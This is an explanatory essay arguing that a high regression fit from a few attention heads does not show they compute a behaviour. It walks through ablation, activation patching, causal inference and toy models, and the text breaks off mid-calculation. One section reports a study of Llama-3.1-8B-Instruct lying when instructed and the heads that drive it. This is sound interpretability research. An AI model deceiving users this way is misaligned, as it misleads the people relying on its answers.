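# Why a high regression fit from a few attention heads does not show that those heads compute a behaviour

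## What it means to predict a behaviour from a few attention heads

Large language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study closely, has 144 heads, and Qwen3-4B, a newer open model, has 1,152. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network do, can often predict a model's output closely from only a few heads. They record those heads' activity on a few hundred prompts and fit a linear regression that accounts for most of the variation in the output.

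Attention heads that predict a behaviour may merely vary along with it, and altering them may then leave the behaviour unchanged. This matters because it is easy to conclude that such heads compute the output, and people act on such conclusions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews work that suppresses toxic text by altering selected heads.

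### From the heads to the output

The usual description of a transformer's internals comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, called its embedding. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately.

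A head multiplies the stream at the current position and at every earlier one by a matrix, which gives a "value" vector for each. It takes a weighted average of these values, multiplies the average by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. To compute the weights, the head takes the dot product of a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each of the same positions. It scales these dot products and passes them through a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. So different matrices determine how much weight each position gets and what content is copied from it. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and the layer's attention output is the sum of their outputs.

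After the last layer the model normalises the stream at the final position, which mostly means dividing it by its overall size, and multiplies it by an output matrix. This yields a logit for every token in the vocabulary: the score the token has before a final softmax turns scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are nearly one too. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, write the difference between the logits of two candidate answers as

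logit difference = (w·e + Σ w·aᵢ + Σ w·mₗ) / ρ

where e is the embedding, aᵢ the output of head i and mₗ the output of the MLP in layer l, all at the last position. The vector w is the difference between the two answers' entries in the output matrix, with the normalisation's fixed gains folded in, and ρ is the root-mean-square size of the final stream. Hold ρ at the value it takes on a given prompt, and the difference is a sum with one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP.

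Gao and Gao checked the identity on Qwen3-4B, using prompts that teach the model to label sentences "foo" or "bar" from twelve examples. The terms added up to the model's logit difference with a mean error of 0.045. The logit difference averaged +0.68 in favour of the right label. Heads in layers 30–35 contributed +0.66, heads in layers 21–29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses a version that further splits each head's term into contributions from individual earlier tokens.

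The sum describes a single run. Subtracting a head's term does not give what the model would have produced without that head, because later heads and MLPs take the stream as their input. Removing the head would change their terms and ρ as well. How much this matters varies. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found that these direct terms agreed very closely with the effects of switching heads off in their experiments.

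### One number for a behaviour

In this work, a "behaviour" is a measurable pattern in a model's output on a stated set of prompts. A much-studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural continuation is "Mary". The paper's measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive when the model ranks "Mary" higher.

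A logit difference is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, built from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was the more probable of the two on 99.3% of prompts. Its probability averaged only 49%, presumably because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference measures only the choice between the names. It also detects components that push against the right answer, which is one reason *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends it. Wang and colleagues found two such components in GPT-2, both late heads that write strongly against the correct name.

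### Fitting the regression and scoring it

Suppose researchers want to predict the Mary–John score from five of GPT-2's 144 heads. They run the model on 500 prompts of this kind and, at the last token of each, record the score and something from each head. It may be a single number, such as the head's own term in the sum or the attention weight it places on "Mary", or it may be the head's whole output vector. With one number per head, z₁ to z₅, the regression is

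predicted score = b + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + c₅z₅

and fitting means choosing b and the weights c to make the squared errors as small as possible. The researchers then apply the same weights to prompts that played no part in the fit and compute

R² = 1 − (residual variance / total variance).

The residual variance is the average squared gap between the score and its prediction. The total variance is the same average when the prediction is always the mean score. If the total is 4 and the residual is 0.4, R² is 0.9. On a more uniform set of prompts, where the total variance is only 0.5, the same residual variance gives an R² of 0.2. The R² for a given set of heads can therefore change with the prompts.

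R² needs to be measured on held-out prompts because it is usually higher on the prompts used for fitting, and the gap widens with the number of predictors. *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) explains that R² lies between 0 and 1 on the data used for fitting but can fall below zero on new data, which means that guessing the mean would have done better. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, derives the expected held-out R² for ordinary least squares when each observation in turn is left out of the fit. Suppose the five heads account for 90% of the variance in the whole population of such prompts. If each head supplies one number, Tipton's formula gives an expected held-out R² of about 0.90 with 500 prompts. If each supplies a vector of 64 numbers, there are 320 predictors, and the expected held-out R² drops to about 0.72 even when the data are as well spread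 as they can be, while R² on the prompts used for the fit would be around 0.96.

Researchers who use a head's whole output vector usually penalise large weights. Studdiford and Lupyan did this in a recent study of Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model. They used the model's heads to predict how often people, not the model, correctly answered each of 433 short problems about everyday cause and effect. For each chosen head, they took the output vector at the last token and fitted a regression with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, leaving out one problem at a time to get a held-out prediction for each problem. They then combined the predictions from all the chosen heads with controls such as word frequency in a second regression, which they also scored on held-out problems. Ten heads were enough to predict differences between problems within 8 of the 11 categories. The procedure would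 be the same with a model's logit difference as the target.

Choosing the heads is also a form of fitting. Searching 144 heads for the best five will turn up some that do well by luck, so the choice of heads and the regression weights both need to be tested on new prompts. Gao and Gao chose every set of heads on one sample of prompts and confirmed it on another.

When the target of this regression is the model's own logit difference, the target is a sum, and the predictors can be terms of that sum. A regression on all the terms, recorded after normalisation, would reach an R² of 1 by arithmetic alone. Five heads can come close either because the rest of the sum hardly varies across the prompts or because it varies in step with the five, and R² alone does not show which is the case.

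### Changing the activity instead of recording it

So far the model has run undisturbed. Ablation and activation patching both interfere with it.

Ablating a head means replacing its output with something uninformative and running the model again to see how the score changes. The simplest replacement is zero, which Studdiford and Lupyan used at every token position. But zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation and used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the head's average output over a reference set of prompts. Their reference prompts kept the sentence templates but used three unrelated names, so the average preserved the grammar but lost the information about which name was the answer. Resampled ablation substitutes the head's output on one other prompt, so the replacement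 is at least a value the head really produces.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model first runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. The model then runs on "The Colosseum is in" and gives "Rome". Finally, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

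The choice of prompts determines what a patching experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model represents the language, and could miss where it represents the landmark. They also distinguish two directions of patching, which can give different results for the same head. Copying an activation from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction, which is the same operation as resampled ablation, tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

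### Four claims that a high R² might seem to support

Someone who learns that five heads predict the Mary–John score with an R² of 0.9 could come away with any of these beliefs:

1. The heads' activity predicts the output.
2. The heads affect the output. Change their activity, leave everything before them alone, and the score moves.
3. The output depends on the heads. Without what they contribute, the model no longer puts Mary ahead of John.
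4. The heads carry out the step that turns the inputs into the answer.

R² measures prediction, and each of the other three claims can be false even when the prediction is accurate. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out which claims each kind of evidence supports, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as its example. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, though this is still not enough to identify the mechanism.

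Showing either effect or dependence requires an intervention, but dependence is a much stronger claim. A head that adds 0.2 to a score of 3.56 affects the score, but the model would very likely still put Mary first without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a necessary component as one whose removal makes the behaviour disappear. In ablation experiments, researchers often report only a drop in the score, and how large a drop counts as dependence is a matter of judgement. Dependence also doesn't show what a head contributes. According to Quirke (2026) in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ablation identifies heads worth studying but doesn't explain why they matter.

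Only the fourth claim amounts to computing the behaviour. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use the example of a cash register, which they describe at three levels, following the vision scientist David Marr. At the most abstract level, the register adds. The next level is the procedure it uses, which is to add the least significant digits first and carry when the sum reaches ten. The lowest level is the physical parts that implement the procedure. Saying that a part computes the total means matching it to a piece of the procedure. The mechanism that adds and carries can be matched this way, but the display cannot, even if it shows the total exactly.

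For the Mary and John prompts, Wang and colleagues describe a three-step procedure: identify the names so far (Mary, John, John), remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They matched these steps to different groups of heads within a circuit of 26 heads. Anyone who claims that certain heads compute the answer therefore needs to say which step those heads perform, and to show that the result of that step is absent from their input and present in their output.

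## The case for relying on a high fit

There are two main arguments for giving weight to a high R². The first is that heads that predict the output this well must be where the model produces it. The second is that predicting the output is a worthwhile goal in itself, wherever the model produces it.

### Heads write directly into the answer

Unlike many good predictors, an attention head is physically connected to what it predicts, because its output goes into the sum that forms the logits. For small transformers without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues expanded the model's equations to write the logits as a sum with one term for each path from the input tokens to the output. In a one-layer model, each head has a single term, and the only other term is for the path straight from the current token's embedding to the logits. Because the terms add, a researcher can study each one separately.

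A second layer creates longer paths, in which one head passes on information that an earlier head moved. To measure how much these paths mattered, Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns of a two-layer model and ran it several times with different limits on how many heads a path could go through. The longer paths improved the model's predictions only slightly.

Five heads predict the Mary–John score with an R² of 0.9. If the predictors are the heads' own terms in the sum, then what these heads write is part of the score as well as correlated with it. The fitted weights offer a further check, because every term enters the sum with a weight of exactly 1. If the rest of the sum is uncorrelated with the five heads, the regression will return weights close to 1. A weight of 2.5 would mean that other components rise and fall with that head, and that its fitted weight includes their contribution.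 An R² of 0.9 with weights near 1 is about the strongest evidence available without intervening on the model.

The two-layer model also shows a limit of this argument. Some of its second-layer heads, called induction heads, continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that came next. They can find the right place only because a first-layer head has already added, at each position, information about the token before it. The copied token reaches the logits through the second-layer heads, so a regression on direct terms would pick those heads and probably miss the first-layer head they depend on. Elhage and colleagues point out that freezing the attention patterns leaves this kind of dependence out of the test. They also suspected that the longer paths would matter more in larger models, because the number of possible pairs of heads grows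 with the square of the number of layers.

### A short list that works on new prompts

The second part of the argument is simplicity. An account that names five of GPT-2's 144 heads and still predicts the score looks like a real discovery about the model. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply ideas from the philosophy of science to explanations of neural networks. They rank simplicity, one form of which is parsimony (positing few entities), among the most important grounds for preferring one explanation to another. They give similar weight to fruitfulness, the success of an explanation on data that nobody had when they devised it, and compare this to performance on a held-out test set. An account that uses five heads and has an R² of 0.9 on new prompts does well on both criteria. Such a fit is also unlikely to be luck, since five irrelevant numbers would have a held-out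 R² of about zero.

But parsimony is weaker support than it looks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves call it slippery, because it is often unclear what counts as an entity and because counting entities ignores how complicated each one is. For example, the previous section's regressions with 5 weights and with 320 are both "five-head" accounts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also discuss description length, the amount of information needed to state the explanation. Description length includes the 320 weights, and would also include any statement of how each head determines which tokens to attend to.

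A more basic difficulty is that a regression fit is a statistical correlation, which doesn't count as a mechanistic explanation under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. They require a step-by-step causal chain from cause to result. Simplicity can help to choose between two proposed mechanisms, but it doesn't make a regression a mechanism.

Held-out testing has a similar limit. It protects against patterns that exist only in the sample, but if some earlier variable drives both the heads and the output, that relationship also holds in the new prompts, and the regression will predict them just as well. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that a correlation is equally consistent with a causal link and a shared cause, and that only an intervention can distinguish them. More prompts of the same kind will make the estimate of R² more precise but won't show which of the two explains the fit.

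### What ablation added in a study of human reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan, whose regression on Gemma 4 12B appeared in the previous section, also ran interventions, so their results give some idea of how much the fit contributes alone. Their problems were short scenarios such as "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around. The painting is BLANK Ali", with a choice between "North of" and "South of". Turning around doesn't move a painting, a mountain or a city, yet the 142 participants averaged 58% on compass problems about nearby objects and 64% on those about distant ones. Language models made similar errors. Studdiford and Lupyan wanted to know whether the human-like pattern came from heads that respond to the abstract relation or from ones that respond to incidental content.

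They chose the heads by intervention before running the regression, not by how well the heads predicted anything. For each problem, they wrote three variants that changed the relation, and with it the right answer, and three that changed only the content, such as replacing the painting with a vase. They then patched each head's activation from a variant into the original problem and measured how far the model's logit difference moved. They classed a head as content-sensitive if patching from the content variants moved the logit difference more, and as abstraction-sensitive if patching from the relation variants did.

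Heads might predict human errors only because unusual wording is hard for both people and models. To control for this, Studdiford and Lupyan added two baselines to the regression: the average probability of each word given the two before it, and the problem's total surprisal under GPT-2, which measures how improbable the text is under that model. Without controls, both groups of heads predicted human accuracy well, but the content-sensitive heads did better, with a held-out R² higher by 0.064 to 0.108 once the regression used six or more heads. With the word statistics, problem category and question format included, the gap fell to 0.003 to 0.051.

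A stricter control also added the model's own logit difference to the regression. An F statistic near 1 means no real improvement, and the values were then only 1.6 to 3.8 for the content-sensitive heads and 0.5 to 2.1 for the abstraction-sensitive ones. The model's output already contained most of what the heads could predict about people.

Studdiford and Lupyan then ablated the top content-sensitive heads by setting them to zero, in growing numbers up to half the heads in the model. After each step, they measured the correlation between the model's logit differences and human accuracy. They did the same with the abstraction-sensitive heads and with heads chosen at random from the rest. Removing even a few content-sensitive heads sharply reduced the correlation, while removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing random ones did. The advantage of content-sensitive over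 random heads also held across 15 models, and it appeared again on a second set of 96 problems in which only the object changed. Human accuracy on these problems could vary widely with the object. For example, 79% of people realised that coffee on the table gets colder when someone turns on the stove, but fewer than 1% realised the same about stew.

The abstraction-sensitive heads significantly predicted human accuracy even with category and question format controlled for. On that result alone, a paper could have presented them as one source of the model's human-like answers, and the ablations are the reason to think they are not.

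The ablation results are not conclusive about the content-sensitive heads, however. Those heads tend to sit in earlier layers, and zeroing an early head at every position disturbs everything after it. The random heads came from across the model and were not matched for depth, so some of the difference may reflect depth. The ablation is also not fully independent of how the heads were chosen, since patching had already selected them for their effect on the model's answers. The direct-path argument helps little here, because no head in Gemma writes into a human participant's answer.

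Much of the first argument still holds for someone who uses a fit to locate a behaviour. A regression on direct terms shows which heads deliver the varying part of the answer, and those heads are a sensible place to start looking. But in this study the evidence about location came from patching and ablation, and the regression would have supported both groups of heads.

### Prediction without a causal claim

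The second argument avoids this problem by making a weaker claim. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers judge an interpretation by whether it predicts a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, even if the features it relies on play no direct part in producing that behaviour.

Li and colleagues tested this on 270 very small transformers, which they trained to accept or reject strings of brackets. A model could reach near-perfect accuracy with either of two rules, because every training string satisfied both or neither. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. For example, "(())" passes both rules, but "())(" passes only the counting rule, because its first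 three symbols include two closing brackets and one opening one. They then gave the models 1,000 new strings that passed the counting rule but failed the nesting rule, so a model that counts would accept them all and a model that checks nesting would reject them all.

The models differed in depth, number of heads per layer, weight decay (a training penalty that keeps a network's weights small) and random seed. All of them classified familiar strings with at least 99% accuracy, but their answers on new strings varied widely. Sixty-six models accepted every new string, and 28 rejected at least nine in ten. Another 18, all with one layer, classified new strings by the first bracket alone. None of them used this rule on the familiar strings, where it would have failed.

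To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked only at its attention on familiar strings, measured at the end-of-string marker, where the model gives its verdict. Some positions in a badly nested string are violations, meaning that the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. A head counted as "hierarchical" if its attention weights cleanly separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contained both. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. But about a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no such head.

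Li and colleagues also tested their predictors on models not used in the fitting. They measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head present | 0.85 | 0.73 |
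| Five summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out models shared their training settings with models already seen, knowing the settings was more useful than knowing the attention patterns. The attention patterns were worth using only when the settings were new. Simple statistics of attention, such as the largest weight, did at least as well as the head with a clear interpretation.

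### Some predictive heads work against the rule

Li and colleagues then asked whether the heads that predict nesting also produce it. They made every head give equal weight to all the tokens available to it and retested the models on the new strings.

The effect of ablation depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. In models that had them, ablation weakened nesting behaviour, as expected if the heads help to carry out the rule. Sign-matching heads attend to violations when the string ends with too many closing brackets, and to the other positions when it doesn't. In models that had these heads, ablation strengthened nesting behaviour, so the heads had been suppressing the rule whose presence they predicted. A component can correlate positively with an outcome it works against, including within a single model. Li and colleagues got the same results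 when they ablated one head at a time, and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern instead of a uniform one.

This result is less dramatic than it first appears, because Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings, whereas the forecasts used behaviour on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on new ones. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. The suppressing heads do exist, and models that have them do tend to follow the nesting rule, but the patterns used in the original forecast more often supported the rule than opposed it.

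The same ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Someone who tested the models only on those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suspect that other components compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. They therefore treat a negative ablation result as weak evidence.

Their second experiment used 79 larger models, still small at about 19 million parameters each, that turn English statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for a sentence like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?". Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three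 layers that, just before the question begins, put more than a fifth of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary. Fifty-nine models had such a head, and those models were more likely to follow the main-clause rule on new sentences.

Ablating these heads had almost no effect. The average probability of choosing the main auxiliary changed by +0.002 with average attention patterns and by −0.007 with uniform ones, and neither change was statistically significant. Accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. These ablations therefore gave no evidence that the predictive heads helped or suppressed the choice of the main auxiliary.

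The head was also only a modest predictor of whether a model followed the main-clause rule. Of the 59 models with the head, 76% followed the rule, and they made up 85% of all the models that did. About 53 of the 79 models therefore followed it, so guessing "main clause" for every model would have been right about 67% of the time. Using the head raises this to about 72%.

### The instrumentalist argument

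Li and colleagues defend their position by drawing on a dispute about what scientific theories are for. Realists hold that a successful theory describes things that exist, such as quarks. Instrumentalists hold that a theory's purpose is to predict what we can observe, whether or not its concepts correspond to anything. On the instrumentalist view, "hierarchical structure" belongs to the researcher's model of the network. The concept is good enough if the traces of that structure allow correct predictions, and no particular head needs to implement it. In terms of Marr's levels, the aim is to identify the rule or procedure a model follows and leave open which parts carry it out.

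Li and colleagues add a comparison with genetics, where researchers often learn from correlations between inherited traits. People with red hair, for instance, tend to respond differently to some painkillers. A doctor could use that fact without supposing that hair affects nerves, and dyeing the hair would not change the response. Interventions in genetics can also mislead. Editing a gene with CRISPR can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, and cells with a defective p53 response are then more likely to survive the editing, so a researcher may unknowingly study an unusual set of cells. If interventions can mislead in cells, they question why isolating a mechanism should be easier in a highly nonlinear network.

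This is a reasonable warning about ablation, which can also put a model into a state that it never reaches in normal use. But the warning doesn't make the correlation any more causal. The hair example works because nobody thinks hair is the mechanism, whereas a paper that reports five heads with an R² of 0.9 usually encourages readers to think that those heads are the mechanism.

### From many models to many prompts

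The evidence from the bracket models also concerns a different kind of prediction, namely whether models with a certain head tend to follow a certain rule. Each observation is a whole model, whereas in a head regression each observation is a prompt given to the same model. A relationship that holds across models may be absent or reversed across prompts. Depth, weight decay and the random seed can produce both a hierarchical head and a nesting rule, which would explain why the two occur together across the 270 models. These factors are constant within one model, so any shared cause there has to vary from prompt to prompt. Repeating the study for Gemma 4 12B would also require training many versions of it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be harder to apply to large models, where single heads have less distinct roles.

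Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict which prompts a model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer correctly. Their five tasks included the Mary and John prompts. They trained one linear probe on the residual stream at the last token, a common default, and another where interventions had located a variable that the model uses to reach its answer. For Mary and John, that variable is whether the answer is the first or second name. They then changed the prompts without changing the task.

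| Mary–John prompts | Probe at the last token (AUROC) | Probe on the causal variable (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Names from another language | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Reworded sentences | 0.44 | 0.67 |

A probe that looked useful on familiar prompts did worse than guessing once the wording changed. The probe on the causal variable lost less accuracy. Over ten such changes across the five tasks, it did better in six and about equally well in the other four. The most reliable method made its predictions by intervention, copying the variable from the test prompt into runs on other prompts and checking whether the output changed as the proposed mechanism implied. It was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and its AUROC with foreign names was 0.997.

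Huang and colleagues also found that some representations in early layers had strong causal effects but were poor at predicting whether the model would be right, probably because the model computes them whether it succeeds or fails. As Li and colleagues say, causal importance and predictive value are different properties. But knowing which features the model used was still valuable for someone interested only in prediction, because those features tended to remain predictive when the prompts changed. Joshi and colleagues make a similar argument in reply to "pragmatic" interpretability, which favours measurable results over explanations. They argue that causal analysis helps to specify when success on a proxy should carry over to new conditions.

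An instrumentalist therefore has to limit the claim to the kinds of prompt already tested and stop using the fit to decide which heads to edit. In the bracket models, ablating sign-matching heads to weaken the nesting rule would have strengthened it.

The usefulness of a high fit also depends on what the regression predicts. Li and colleagues predicted behaviour on strings the models had yet to process, Huang and colleagues predicted whether an answer was right, and Studdiford and Lupyan predicted what people would say. None of these targets was the model's output on the current prompt. A regression of the Mary–John score on five heads predicts only that output. A researcher must run the model to record the heads, and running the model already gives the score. Unless the heads come early enough to give some warning, the only reason to care about the fit is what it might reveal about the mechanism,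 and instrumentalism sets aside claims about the mechanism.

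## Four ways a head can predict the output without computing it

A regression fit describes how the heads behave on ordinary prompts. Using it as evidence about the mechanism requires inferring what would happen if someone changed the heads, and that inference can be far off. Toy models made of one or two equations show how far off, because every cause in them is known.

### Observing a value and setting it

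Regression estimates E[y | h], the average output y over the prompts on which a head's activity happens to be h. An intervention estimates E[y | do(h)], the average output when an experimenter sets the activity to h on every prompt and lets the rest of the model run as usual. In *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the "do" notation, gives a medical example. Complete records of which patients have which symptoms and diseases would not show whether relieving a symptom cures the disease.

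In a model written as equations, do(h = 2) means replacing the equation that normally produces h with h = 2 and leaving the others unchanged. Ablation and activation patching both do this to a head, so its value no longer depends on its usual causes. If h and y share a cause, observing that h is 2 gives information about that cause, and so about y, but setting h to 2 gives no information about the cause.

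The same distinction matters when researchers look for heads to edit. In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied medical models that answer questions about images. In one of their examples, an X-ray clearly shows pneumonia, but a note reading "no cough reported" leads the model to answer that there is no pneumonia. Ranking heads by how well their activity predicts such mistakes could be misleading, because an ambiguous image could change the activity of many heads and also, by a separate route, make a mistake more likely. E[y | h] would then mix a head's own effect with an association that comes from the image. Zhu and colleagues therefore chose heads by suppressing them one at a time and measuring how far the model's preference for the wrong answer fell.

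The four toy models below have the same setup. A variable u, with mean 0 and variance 1, stands for something that earlier layers represent, such as how strongly a prompt favours "Mary". A head's activity is h = u + e, where e is independent of u and has mean 0 and variance 0.05. A transformer is deterministic, so e is not literally random. It stands for whatever else in the prompt affects the head. All the variables follow normal distributions, which makes the best prediction of y from h a straight line, with

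slope = cov(h, y) / var(h)

R² = cov(h, y)² / (var(h) × var(y))

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much two variables vary together, and var(h) is 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 in every model.

### A shared cause

Let the score be y = u. The causal graph has an arrow from u to h and one from u to y, but none between h and y. Since h and y share only u, which has variance 1, their covariance is 1. Regressing y on h gives a slope of 1/1.05 = 0.952 and an R² of 1/(1.05 × 1) = 0.952.

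On prompts where h happens to be 2, the score averages 1.90. If an experimenter sets h to 2 on every prompt, the average score stays at 0. Ablating the head does not change the score on any prompt.

In a transformer, a head like this would respond to the evidence for "Mary" but write its output in a direction that doesn't affect the choice of name. Its term in the logit sum would be zero, so a regression on direct terms would not select it, but a regression on its attention weights or its whole output vector could. Resampled ablation exposes such a head by replacing its values with those from other prompts while leaving u unchanged. If the head computed the score, the score would change with the substituted values, but here it stays the same.

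### A shared cause in Llama

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *Representations in Motion*, although there the heads are the cause and the predictor is a geometric pattern in the residual stream. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether statements such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country" were true. Some prompts called for honest answers and others told the model to lie. At each layer, they defined the "factuality direction" as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements.

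In the early layers, the factuality direction is about the same whether the model is told to be honest or to lie. The two directions separate from around layer 9 and are nearly opposite by the late layers. Yang and colleagues measure this rotation as the largest drop in cosine similarity between the two directions from an early layer to a late one, where 0 means no rotation and 2 means a complete reversal. The drop averaged 1.45 on prompts where the model lied as instructed and 1.03 where it failed to, though the second average comes from only six prompts.

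Rotation therefore accompanies lying. Yang and colleagues took each head's average activation over lying runs and patched it into honest runs, using 20 different instructions to lie and up to 100 statements for each. Patching most heads had little or no effect on the answer, but patching a handful, mostly in layers 13 to 15, had a large effect. Patching the strongest heads together recovered most of the effect on the answer, and the rotation grew along with it. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads changed almost nothing in either the answer or the rotation.

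Yang and colleagues conclude that the rotation and the behaviour have "some common cause", and add that the results do not directly establish an effect of rotation on behaviour. Their introduction goes further and describes evidence for a causal link between the two. The experiment supports the claim that the heads affect both the rotation and the answer, but leaves open whether they change the answer by way of the rotation. One test would be to patch the heads while holding the factuality direction where it is in honest runs, and see whether the model still lies.

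The rotation may be partly a by-product of the reversed answers. The residual stream at the end of the model determines the answer, so once a model is about to call true statements false, its late activations for true statements should come to resemble those for false ones, at least at the position where it answers. Almost any intervention that reversed the answers would then produce some late rotation. The patched heads also cannot explain all of the rotation, because a head in layer 13 cannot affect layer 9, where the rotation begins. Something earlier must start it, perhaps a component that responds to the instruction itself.

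### A readout

Suppose earlier layers add two numbers, giving s = a + b, scaled so that s has variance 1. Here the sum s replaces u. The head copies s, so h = s + e, and the score is y = h. The graph is a chain, with arrows from a and b to s, from s to h, and from h to y.

The regression has an R² of 1 and a slope of 1. It also gives the head's effect correctly, since raising h by 1 raises y by 1. Ablating the head by fixing h at its average removes all variation in the score. But the addition was finished before the head acted, so none of this evidence shows that the head does the addition.

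The regression also ranks the head, which copies s, above the adder, which computes it. The adder predicts the score with an R² of only 1/(1 × 1.05) = 0.952, because the score includes the head's copying error. If both are in the regression, the head gets a weight of 1 and the adder gets 0. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) derived the general rule in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. When one brain signal affects a response only through another, the earlier signal is a cause of the response but adds no predictive value once the later one is in the model.

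An experimenter has to intervene on a head's input to tell whether it copies s or adds the two numbers. In a run on "3 + 5", they can replace s with its value from a run on "4 + 7" and leave the representations of 3 and 5 in place. The head's output will change to 11 if it copies s and stay at 8 if it adds. The opposite test holds s at 8 and changes the two numbers. Both tests require the experimenter to have already found s. They also need a control, since a large enough change to a head's input might disturb its output whatever the change represents. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that such a control must be specific to the variable being tested. Here, the control could be to patch in activations from "2 + 6", which change the numbers but not the sum and so should not change the answer. The next section discusses this problem in GPT-J's addition heads.

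### Redundancy

In another case, ten heads each receive u with their own independent noise, and y is the average of the ten. Averaging cuts the noise variance to 0.005, so var(y) is 1.005. The covariance between any one head and y is also 1.005, with 1 from u and 0.005 from the head's own noise, a tenth of which goes into the average. Regressing y on one head therefore gives a slope of 1.005/1.05 = 0.957 and an R² of 0.957.

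But raising one head by 1 while leaving the others alone raises the score by only 0.1. The regression slope is almost ten times too large because, on ordinary prompts, whatever raises one head also raises the other nine.

Including more heads in the regression raises the R², but the R² still overstates how much those heads contribute. A regression on five of the ten heads has an R² of 1.005/1.01 = 0.995 and gives each head a weight of 0.199, which is twice its true effect. Ablating all five would halve the typical score, but someone who read the R² as their share of the work would conclude that they do nearly all of it.

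Researchers can detect redundancy by ablating the heads one at a time and then in growing groups. If a single head were responsible, ablating it would remove the whole score. Here each ablation removes a tenth of it. Real heads may behave less regularly, since some may compensate when others are ablated. How similar real heads are has to be measured, which a later section covers.

### Opposition

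In the last model, the head works against the answer it predicts: y = 1.5u − 0.4h. There are arrows from u to h, from u to y and from h to y, and the effect of h on y is negative. Substituting u + e for h gives y = 1.1u − 0.4e. From there,

cov(h, y) = 1.1 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 1.08

var(y) = 1.1² + 0.4² × 0.05 = 1.218

slope = 1.08 / 1.05 = +1.03

R² = 1.08² / (1.05 × 1.218) = 0.912

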